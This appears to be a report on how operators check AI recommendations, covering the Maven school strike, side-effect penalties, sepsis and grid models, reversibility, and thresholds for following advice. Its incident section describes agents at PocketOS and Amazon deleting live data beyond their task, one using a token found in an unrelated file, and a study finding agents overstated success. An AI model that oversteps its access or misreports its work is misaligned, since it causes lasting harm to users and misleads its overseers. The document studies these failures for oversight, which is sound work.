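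Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes what Claude contributed to the recommendation of the school.

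A more capable model might not have prevented the strike. If Maven had only the database entry, it could have reproduced the entry perfectly and still recommended a school as a target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. US targeting procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone used it here.

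Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it, and any other tool that relies on the database will repeat the mistake. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect data could cause another such strike.

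### How to trace a claim

These incidents show where a check was needed, but two incidents can't prove that a particular procedure works. The steps below would add little work to most reports, because the more demanding steps apply only to claims that could lead to serious action.

Whoever writes the report should mark each claim that came from a model right where it appears. An invented version of the ship report might read: "The manifest lists 40 crates of steel tubing (manifest, page 3). The tubing is for enriching uranium (chatbot's inference, unconfirmed)." A reader can then see which sentence needs checking. A general notice that AI helped to write the report would not show this, and readers would soon ignore it if nearly every report had one. When an analyst uses AI to put a draft into a standard format, as happened with the ship report, the model may drop a phrase like "unconfirmed",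 so someone should compare the formatted version with the draft.

The next step is to find the original record for the claim the action depends on. To identify that claim, a reader can suppose that each claim in the report is false and ask whether the action would still make sense. The plan to board might stand if the report had the ship's length wrong, but there would be no reason to board if the cargo was ordinary. An official should open the manifest and the intercepted messages and confirm that they concern this ship on this voyage and support the claim about its cargo. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't replace this check, because the same model produces the reply and may repeat the mistake. The official should also check the chatbot's references, since a language model can cite a document that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. If no one can find a record, the official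 should treat the claim only as a lead to investigate.

Finding a database entry isn't enough, because the entry may be wrong, as it was in the Minab strike. The person checking also has to find the observation behind the entry and when it was made. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery in the Minab case was seven years old. Imagery that old is weak evidence of how people are using a building today.

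The claim then needs support from a source that does not share its origin. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a particular ship is carrying nuclear components, or odds of 1 to 99. A report that is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50%. But if the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at about 9%.

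Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and AI makes it easier because one finding can quickly reappear in several summaries. For the ship, photographs of the loading or port records might have been an independent source. For the school, Maven's recommendation could not confirm the database entry if it was based on that entry. Recent satellite images or a public map could have contradicted both. The Los Angeles Times raised the possibility of an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with any conflict passed to a person. Public maps can also be wrong, but their mistakes are unlikely to match those in a military database.

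How much checking is enough depends on what the operator could not undo if the claim turned out to be false. For the ship, the requirements might have looked like this:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Checking needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the ship by satellite | There is nothing to undo | Mark the cargo claim as a chatbot's inference |
| Send aircraft towards the ship | Mostly, although China might notice and respond | Read the manifest and the intercepted messages |
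| Board the ship | No | Find an independent source and have someone outside the analyst's team review the evidence |

When time is short, aircraft can set off while the last checks continue, if someone has the authority to hold back the boarding party until the results arrive.

Under these rules, the ship report should have been stopped well before any aircraft took off. The first reader would have seen from the mark that a chatbot had identified the cargo, asked for the manifest and the intercepted messages, and probably found the error that officials found later when they looked into the report. If the records had been too vague to settle what was on board, the claim would have remained unconfirmed, which could have justified watching the ship but not boarding it.

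## Checking a recommended action for side effects

A recommended action can have harmful side effects even when every claim supporting it is true, because consequences left out of the model's objective don't affect the action's score.

### What the objective leaves out

The cost of an action *a* has two parts. The stated cost, *S*(*a*), is the part the model tries to minimise. The omitted cost, *O*(*a*), covers everything else that people care about. The true cost is

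*C*(*a*) = *S*(*a*) + *O*(*a*).

Suppose a model compares two ways to relieve an overloaded power line. The first has a stated cost of 2 and an omitted cost of 9, because it leaves a hospital with only one supply line. The second has a stated cost of 5 and an omitted cost of 1. The model recommends the first, although its true cost is 11 and the second's is only 6. In general, choosing *a* over *b* is a mistake if

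*O*(*a*) − *O*(*b*) > *S*(*b*) − *S*(*a*).

An operator can use this comparison without exact figures. A small side effect is enough to reverse the order of two actions with nearly the same stated cost, but if the model's choice has a much lower stated cost, only a large side effect would reverse it.

Better optimisation can make side effects worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a system in which several things people value compete for limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its lowest possible value. If any omitted thing were above its minimum, the system could improve its score by taking more resources from it.

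One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that each value starts at 5 and that none can fall below zero. A system told to maximise only the first two would raise each to about 7.1 and reduce the others to zero. The sum of those two would rise from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four would fall from 20 to 14.1.

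The proof concerns a system that keeps optimising until it has nothing more to gain, and a single recommendation doesn't optimise to that point. In the paper's simulation of the website, total value rose at first and fell later. An organisation could therefore benefit from a model's early recommendations and discover the omitted costs only after following the model for months.

### Constraints, penalties and asking a person

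Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting how much the system changes and letting people revise the objective as they see the results. The simplest limit is a hard constraint, a rule that excludes an action however well it scores. For example, a grid company could forbid any action that overloads a power line.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that constraints work well only if designers know exactly what the system must avoid. A robot that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break eggs. They prefer a penalty that grows with the size of the disruption, so that the system acts to maximise

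*r* − *βd*,

where *r* is the reward for doing the task, *d* measures how far the result departs from a baseline, and *β* sets how much that departure counts. A robot crossing a room would then walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. It would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

The choice of baseline affects what the system does. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the system may prevent changes that other people make. In one simulated test, it took a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system never acted, it may undo the good it has done. After earning its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, a robot put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both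 problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by including effects that appear later.

They also needed a measure that distinguishes a small irreversible change from a large one. Theirs is the average loss of reachable states:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0).

Here *N* is the number of possible states, *x* is the state after the action, *b* is the baseline, and *R* measures how easily the system can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the second state is reachable from the first and 0 if it is not. Suppose a grid has 100 possible configurations and could reach all of them if nobody acted. An action that makes five of them unreachable gets a penalty of 0.05, and one that makes 60 unreachable gets 0.60. If the grid could not return to the baseline after either action, a measure based only on whether it could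 return would give both the maximum penalty.

These experiments used tiny simulated worlds where software could list every state. No one can do that for a hospital or a national grid, and a penalty also counts all lost options equally unless someone weights them. The third remedy is to ask a person, who may know about a harm that no one wrote down. This helps only if the person has enough time and information to find it.

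### Adding limits to the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a medical system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, needed such limits. It learned to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients with sepsis. It divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 groups. For each group, it compared 25 combinations of the two doses and chose the one with the highest estimated chance of long-term survival.

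In records from other US hospitals, patients died least often when their doctors had given doses close to those the model recommended. Patients who were less ill may have been more likely both to receive those doses and to survive, so this doesn't prove that the doses prevented deaths.

The model considered only the patient's current condition, so it could recommend a dose far from the previous one without penalty. In 2020, Yan Jia and colleagues objected that such a system could recommend sudden, large changes in the vasopressor dose. Doctors change the dose gradually because an abrupt change can harm the patient. Jia's team trained a modified version that was less likely to recommend large changes.

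In 2022, Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of dangerous decision, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure. On past records, the original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four categories, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then changed the model's objective to penalise these decisions, which made it safer by this measure without lowering its estimated performance. The records may leave out a doctor's good reason for a dose that looks dangerous, so the comparison could be unfair to the doctors.

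### Testing an action before taking it

An operator can look for costs that a model's objective omits, although they can't rewrite the objective during a shift. In this invented example, line A on a power grid is at 108% of its limit. A model recommends a switching action, which opens or closes circuit breakers to reroute power.

The operator first checks what the action affects besides line A. Power diverted from line A has to flow somewhere else, so the operator simulates the action and looks at the whole area. In the simulation, the load on line A falls to 92% of its limit, and the load on line B rises from 80% to 97%. Every line is within its limit, so the action removes the overload.

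The next step is contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid could withstand the sudden loss of any single piece of equipment. Line B has a limit of 200 megawatts and would carry 194 after the switch. Line C would carry 120 megawatts, and if it failed, 40% of that power would move to line B. Line B would then carry 194 + 48 = 242 megawatts, or 121% of its limit, so the recommended action fails this test. Line B might overheat and disconnect, pushing its power onto other lines.

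The action would pass only if line B carried no more than 152 megawatts, or 76% of its limit, before the failure. The operator could try combining the switch with lower output from a power plant that feeds line B and higher output from a plant elsewhere.

| Action | Line A now | Line B now | Highest load if line C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 108% | 80% | 115% (line A) |
| Switch | 92% | 97% | 121% (line B) |
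| Switch and move generation | 94% | 75% | 99% (line B) |

Doing nothing belongs in the table because a recommendation can be judged only against an alternative. Here, doing nothing leaves an overload in place, but if line C failed, the grid would be slightly less overloaded than if the switch had been made. The comparison should also use what will happen without the action, which may differ from the present state. If demand is about to fall, line A's overload might clear within ten minutes.

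The operator also needs to know whether the switch can be undone in time. Many lines can carry more than their normal limit for a short period. If line B could carry 121% of its limit for 15 minutes and the operator could reverse the switch or reduce generation within five, the action might be acceptable, but not if the breakers were slow or unreliable.

### What a simulation can miss

Grid engineers already test actions in simulation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that these engineers have little automated decision support and rely mostly on manual exploration, simulation and experience. A what-if simulation lets them identify a bad action without taking it, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

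The simulator's first weakness is that its predictions can be wrong. If it has the wrong position for one breaker, it tests the action on a grid that differs from the real one. Even with the right inputs, its predictions are approximate. If past comparisons with real measurements showed errors of up to five percentage points, the predicted 97% on line B could turn out to be 102%. An operator should therefore leave a margin based on the size of the simulator's past errors.

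A simulator also shows only the consequences its designers included. One that calculates line loads and voltages may not show that a repair crew is working on a line or that the action leaves a hospital dependent on a single cable. If the model and the simulator both omit a side effect, a successful simulation doesn't rule it out. The operator has to look for such effects in maintenance schedules and customer lists, or ask colleagues in the field.

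Running time can be a problem too. If a grid has 1,000 components and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing the failure of each component alone takes 100 seconds. Testing every pair of failures takes 499,500 runs, or about 14 hours, so operators have to select the pairs most likely to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers during a storm.

Simulating an industrial process can take even longer. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, in an article from the automation company ABB, explain that simulators for moderately complex oil, gas and chemical processes run only five to ten times faster than the process itself. If a plant takes an hour to settle after a change, the operator waits 6 to 12 minutes for each simulated test, which is too slow to compare several actions while a fault is developing.

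ABB trained a neural network to imitate a plant's response, as a faster substitute for a simulator. On Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform, operators wanted to know what would happen if they changed the speed of a main pump that returns water to the well. The network predicted the effect ten minutes ahead on signals related to an automatic shutdown. ABB describes the trial as successful but gives no error rates, and it has an interest in selling the system. A network like this learns from actions that operators have taken before, so it's least dependable for unusual actions, which are the ones operators most need to test. Operators could use the network to narrow down the options, then run the slower simulator on the action they intend to take.

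### A test of a grid assistant

PNNL tested ACAT, a model that recommends actions for contingencies on the grid. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an early prototype. ACAT compares a troubled grid with known stable states, works out steps to reach a stable state, and uses a neural network to check whether those steps would cause further violations.

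One experienced participant worked through seven scenarios on a standard test grid, with and without ACAT. The participant could try actions on a study console before carrying them out on a second console that stood in for the real grid. A printed manual set the limits. It allowed load shedding (cutting off some customers) only if the voltage was below 90% of normal and might collapse.

ACAT recommended load shedding too often and increased generation too rarely. It never suggested starting an idle power plant or switching a line, both common remedies. The participant solved all seven scenarios without cutting anyone off. Wenskovitch and colleagues note that developers of working systems often build in strict rules about cost and safety, whereas ACAT's developers had so far concentrated on accurate advice. A plausible explanation is that ACAT gave too little weight to the harm of cutting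 off customers. If so, its plans could restore the voltage but still be worse than what an operator would do unaided.

ACAT helped in one scenario, where a transformer had failed. The participant made about half as many changes to the grid with ACAT as in the first attempt without it, measured by a score combining switching and changes in generation. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the score was also lower than in a repeat attempt without ACAT. In four other scenarios, the participant made more changes with ACAT. The participant said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem alone, partly because ACAT identified substations by number instead of name.

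Two of the scenarios show how a what-if test can fail in practice. In one, the participant found a complete solution on the study console but left out a step on the other console, confident that a single action would be enough. This left violations on the simulated real grid that the tested solution would have removed. An operator who changes an action after testing it needs to test it again.

In the hardest scenario, the grid was possibly one failure away from a blackout, and the simulator couldn't find a solution. The participant had to work from the manual and, when it was available, ACAT's advice. When a simulator returns no answer, it hasn't shown that an action is safe, and this failure is most likely in an emergency. The fallback therefore needs instructions for working without the simulator.

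With one participant, the experiment can't show whether ACAT would help or hinder operators in general. It still revealed a recommendation that operators would reject and missing options that an accuracy test would not have caught. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a different design for a grid assistant, which would warn the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. That would give the operator more time to run the simulations, but it would not reveal the side effects of an action the assistant was confident in.

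### Whether an action can be undone

An action may need less checking beforehand if an operator can reverse it, but people can easily overestimate how much reversing it will restore. For example, reconnecting customers after load shedding restores their power, but it doesn't recover a batch that spoiled in a factory during the outage.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly: someone must have a full record of that state, the person or system that acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of a setting's previous value meets the first condition but may not meet the others.

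One scheme sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects cannot be undone, such as sending a message to an outsider. If the software doesn't recognise an action's effects, it puts the action in the most restrictive class. This is a sensible default for an operator too, since an unfamiliar action may be irreversible.

Restoring the old state can itself cause harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else then made a legitimate change, and the software restored the saved copy, which removed both changes. A method that compared the versions could keep both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping changes. In a database test, undoing an agent's new table also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then matched its old state, so a simple comparison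 would not have revealed the loss.

People may also disagree about what is reversible. One of the two authors rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI. Only 75 ratings matched the project's draft list, and 67 were more restrictive. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. An operator should settle those questions for the particular action, because a label such as "reversible" may hide them.

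Asking a person to approve every action that cannot be exactly undone also takes time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rule to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack and found that it would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. That might be manageable for one agent, but an operator supervising 50 agents would face about 80 requests if each agent did one run.

### When an agent's fix causes wider damage

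Companies now let AI agents repair their computing systems. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automatic control of a plant, since both involve acting to keep a system healthy. The same checks apply, but an agent can act before anyone has made them.

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an agent using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command. The volume held the live customer database, and the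 deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The deletion did affect more than staging, but a language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

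Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised safeguards didn't stop the command, and Railway, which carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks and that its backups were on the same volume as the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes both points in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed, although the setup process hadn't made the choice obvious, and that Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote about the deletion, and Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got it back.

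Abdelwahab attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task, but also admits a flaw in Railway's system. People who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that both methods now allow 48 hours. That delay would probably have limited the damage to a short interruption, whatever led the agent to send the command.

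The deletion was not reversible for PocketOS under the conditions that Waghmare and Sufi describe, because the company couldn't restore the surviving copy without Railway. Comparing the deletion with doing nothing would have been just as useful. If the agent had stopped and asked, the only known downside would have been a delay to work in a test area.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 on a disputed incident at Amazon, in which a system for tracking cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that its plan was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

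Amazon replied that the cause was a user's error in setting access permissions, and that any tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. It described the interruption as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions. It also rejected the newspaper's report of a second outage involving its AI tools. The two explanations of the December incident are compatible, because the agent chose what to delete from what its permissions allowed. Amazon has since required a second person to review changes to live systems, which could catch a bad action under either explanation.

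*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, with four kinds of problems added. One was an error message that left it unclear whether a change had gone through. An agent that tries again after such a message might pay a bill twice. This problem alone made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had previously completed. Stronger models lost more from messages in which someone other than the user asked for a change to the task.

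With all four kinds of trouble present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. That drop includes failures caused by misleading instructions, so it doesn't measure side effects alone. Agents overstated their success in 61.4% of runs, up from 27.4%. A run could also pass the task's original test and still contain an unwanted change elsewhere. The team found such changes by examining the databases and command records. An operator should check an agent's fix the same way, by inspecting the affected systems, including those the agent had no reason to touch, before accepting its report or letting it try again.

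## Deciding whether to follow, change or refuse a recommendation

After checking the evidence and the side effects, an operator may still doubt a recommendation. Refusing it can do as much harm as following it. The choice depends on how likely the recommendation is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A rule for following or refusing

A recommendation is right here if following it would turn out better than using the fallback, side effects included. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *C*₁ the loss from following a wrong recommendation, and *C*₂ the loss from refusing a right one. Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the better choice.

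An operator who follows the recommendation loses *C*₁ with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss (the average over many such cases) is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. An operator who refuses has an expected loss of *pC*₂. Following is better when (1 − *p*)*C*₁ < *pC*₂, or

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If following a wrong recommendation is as bad as refusing a right one, the operator should follow any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If following a wrong one is nine times as bad, the operator needs to be 90% sure the recommendation is right before following it.

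Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and operators find 5% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones strange. Out of 2,000 recommendations, 1,900 are right and 95 of those look strange, while 100 are wrong and 60 of those look strange. So 95 of the 155 strange recommendations are right. Looking strange lowers the probability that a recommendation is right from 95% to 61%, but the recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong.

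Suppose the model recommends disconnecting a power line. Disconnecting it wrongly would cause a blackout, with a loss of 10, and refusing wrongly would cause some wear on the equipment, with a loss of 2. The operator should follow the recommendation only if the probability that it is right is above 10/12, or 83%. Here the expected loss is 3.9 from following and 1.2 from refusing, so the operator should refuse.

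If the model instead recommends sending a crew to inspect a transformer, the losses might be reversed, with a loss of 2 for a needless trip and 10 for a missed fault. The threshold for following the recommendation then falls to 17%, so the operator should send the crew, even though the recommendation looks just as strange.

A recommendation from this model that doesn't look strange has a 98% chance of being right. Refusing it makes sense only if following a wrong recommendation is more than 45 times as bad as refusing a right one.

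### Where the numbers come from

The estimate of the model's accuracy should come from a silent trial or from logs of its past outputs under similar conditions. Operators can learn how well an output's strangeness predicts error by recording their doubts before they know the outcome and later comparing them with what happened. The 5% in the example may be too low, since the physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations.

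An operator who refuses a recommendation may never learn whether it was right, which leaves a gap in these records. In breast screening, later diagnoses can partly fill that gap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran Google's AI on 115,973 old British mammograms and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI flagged 25% of the cancers that doctors found only between screenings. Many of those flags would have looked like false alarms at the time of the scan.

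A hospital can estimate the losses from past incidents, and only the ratio between the losses matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient visits. Hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients. But clinicians may have responded faster to patients who differed in other ways, so a hospital should treat this figure as a rough guide to *C*₂.

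The table shows what happens to the two decisions if one of the example's numbers is wrong.

| Change to the example | Chance that a strange output is right | Disconnect the line? (83% needed) | Send the crew? (17% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | No | Yes |
| Model is right 99% of the time | 89% | Yes | Yes |
| Model is right 80% of the time | 25% | No | Yes |
| 20% of right outputs look strange | 86% | Yes | Yes |
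| 1% of right outputs look strange | 24% | No | Yes |
| 30% of wrong outputs look strange | 76% | No | Yes |

Sending the crew is the better choice in every row. The decision whether to disconnect the line is less robust, and an operator who calls too many good outputs strange would get it wrong. Errors in the estimated losses matter less. At 61%, the operator should disconnect the line only if a wrong disconnection is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The example assumes it is five times as bad, so refusing would still be the better choice if that ratio were three times too high.

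An operator with seconds to decide can't do this arithmetic, so the organisation has to turn it into rules beforehand.

### When a further check is worth the delay

With more time, the operator can look for further evidence. In the power line example, suppose a second instrument is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's. The operator disconnects the line if the instrument confirms the recommendation and refuses if it doesn't. The expected loss falls from 1.23 to 0.51, of which 0.39 comes from following wrong recommendations that the instrument confirms and 0.12 from refusing right ones that it contradicts.

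The check saves 0.72, so it is worth making if the delay loses less than that. If each minute of waiting loses 0.3, the operator has about 2.4 minutes to check.

The same instrument is much less useful for deciding whether to send a crew, where it saves only 0.08. An instrument that was right 80% of the time would save nothing. Even if its reading contradicted the recommendation, the chance that the transformer needed inspecting would be 28%, still above the 17% threshold for sending a crew. Before asking for more evidence, an operator should know which result would change the decision.

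German radiologists have used a quick second look on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that shows an alert when a radiologist, reading unaided, calls a scan clear but the AI rates it highly suspicious. The alert marks the area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with this software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses.

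Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on a scan with an alert and 30 seconds on one that the AI had not classified. If the extra 69 seconds went on the second look, the alerts added about 43 hours of reading time, or 13 minutes for each cancer found after an alert. This figure is rough, because scans with alerts may be harder to read and a second radiologist might have found some of the cancers anyway. A minute's delay does not harm a screening patient, so the check is worthwhile in screening, but it may take too long in work such as air traffic control.

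Passing the decision to a colleague is another kind of check, and the same test applies. It helps most if the colleague has information the operator lacks. An operator who has no authority to accept a risk to people should also escalate any decision that would create that risk, even if they calculate that acting is the better choice.

### Taking part of the recommended step

When a recommendation is an amount, such as a drug dose or a change in a generator's output, an operator can apply part of it and see what happens. Whether this lowers the expected loss depends on how the harm grows with the size of the mistake.

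If harm grows in proportion to the size of the step, a partial step is never better than both following the recommendation fully and refusing it, unless it produces useful information. In the example with losses of 10 and 2, the expected loss is 1.9 for a quarter of the step and 1.2 for refusing. But harm often grows faster than the step does. For example, a slightly high dose may do almost no harm, while a very high one is dangerous.

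Suppose harm grows with the square of the error. If the recommendation is wrong, taking a quarter of the recommended step does one-sixteenth of the harm of taking the full step. If it is right, the operator falls three-quarters of a step short and bears nine-sixteenths of the loss from refusing. The expected loss is 0.93, lower than for either following the recommendation in full or refusing it.

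A partial step is most useful when the operator can reverse it and its effects appear quickly. For example, a doctor can raise a vasopressor dose a little and watch the patient's blood pressure. Some actions, such as opening a circuit breaker, can't be taken partially.

### How physicians improved weak advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians often adjust a recommendation instead of accepting or refusing it. The study's AI advises on fluids and vasopressors for sepsis patients. It finds the 100 most similar situations in past records, calculates the death rate under each of up to twelve treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate.

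The team first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored better than the treatments doctors had chosen. But the advantage disappeared in the cases where doctors most needed help, which were patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients for whom several very different treatments looked reasonable. The advantage held for patients who were simply more severely ill.

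The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, based on real patients. For each case, five sepsis experts had rated 14 to 16 possible treatments, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The team randomly assigned each physician one type of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

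| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

The 47.1% comes from one randomly chosen case that each physician handled without advice, rather than from a separate group. None of the three types of advice led to results significantly different from that figure. Physicians with a single recommendation did nine percentage points better than physicians did unaided, but a gap that large could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). Physicians with a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid.

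The difference between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians did not follow the single recommendation blindly. It doesn't show that the advice helped them, because physicians who ignored it would also have beaten 31.8%.

To see how the advice affected choices, the team arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. Physicians chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they worked unaided. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so some physicians relied on it too much.

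Others chose a plan one step away on the grid, often by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. There were only six cases, so this may partly reflect where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. A small adjustment can fix a recommendation that is slightly wrong, but it won't help if the patient needs the opposite treatment.

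The team had expected that less direct advice would leave physicians more room to think. But contradictory options frustrated some physicians, and 23 in the group shown options to avoid said they would rather be shown what to do. That group also avoided good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed as ones to avoid. Five of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient were in the group shown a single recommendation.

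These results come from written cases and expert ratings, so they don't show whether patients would have done better. Direct advice can also do harm when the error is a bias that appears only across many cases, which is harder to notice than a poor dose for one patient. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias, but recommendations from a biased model led them to choose the police more often when the person was African American.

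### Refusing good advice

People can also refuse advice they should have taken. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms people. The tendency is stronger for tasks that seem to need human insight. Under other conditions, people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

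A single mistake is usually a poor reason to abandon a model. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 outputs, so an operator who gives up after the first error would soon abandon nearly every good model. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a study in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. This is another reason to let operators change a recommendation, provided their changes don't make it worse.

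Expertise doesn't stop people from rejecting good advice. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow poor advice. Experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore a correct AI output, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

One recent estimate of how often people reject good advice is probably much too high. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. The paper reports that in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of 516 trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4%.

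But 516 is almost exactly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in about 44%), so the count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

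In 1988 the US warship Vincennes, which used an older automated combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Air traffic controllers may reject a safe solution because it isn't the one they would have chosen. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional controllers automated advice on keeping aircraft apart. The controllers accepted the advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own style. The matching advice was based on each controller's own earlier solutions, but the same researchers report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that the controllers still rejected it 25% of the time.

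The follow-up suggests that some of the rejections may reflect ordinary variation rather than distrust of the machine, because only ten of 14 controllers solved the same conflict consistently all four times they saw it. The team also told five experienced controllers that the advice came either from a colleague or from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whatever the supposed source, and two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The group was too small to show whether the source matters.

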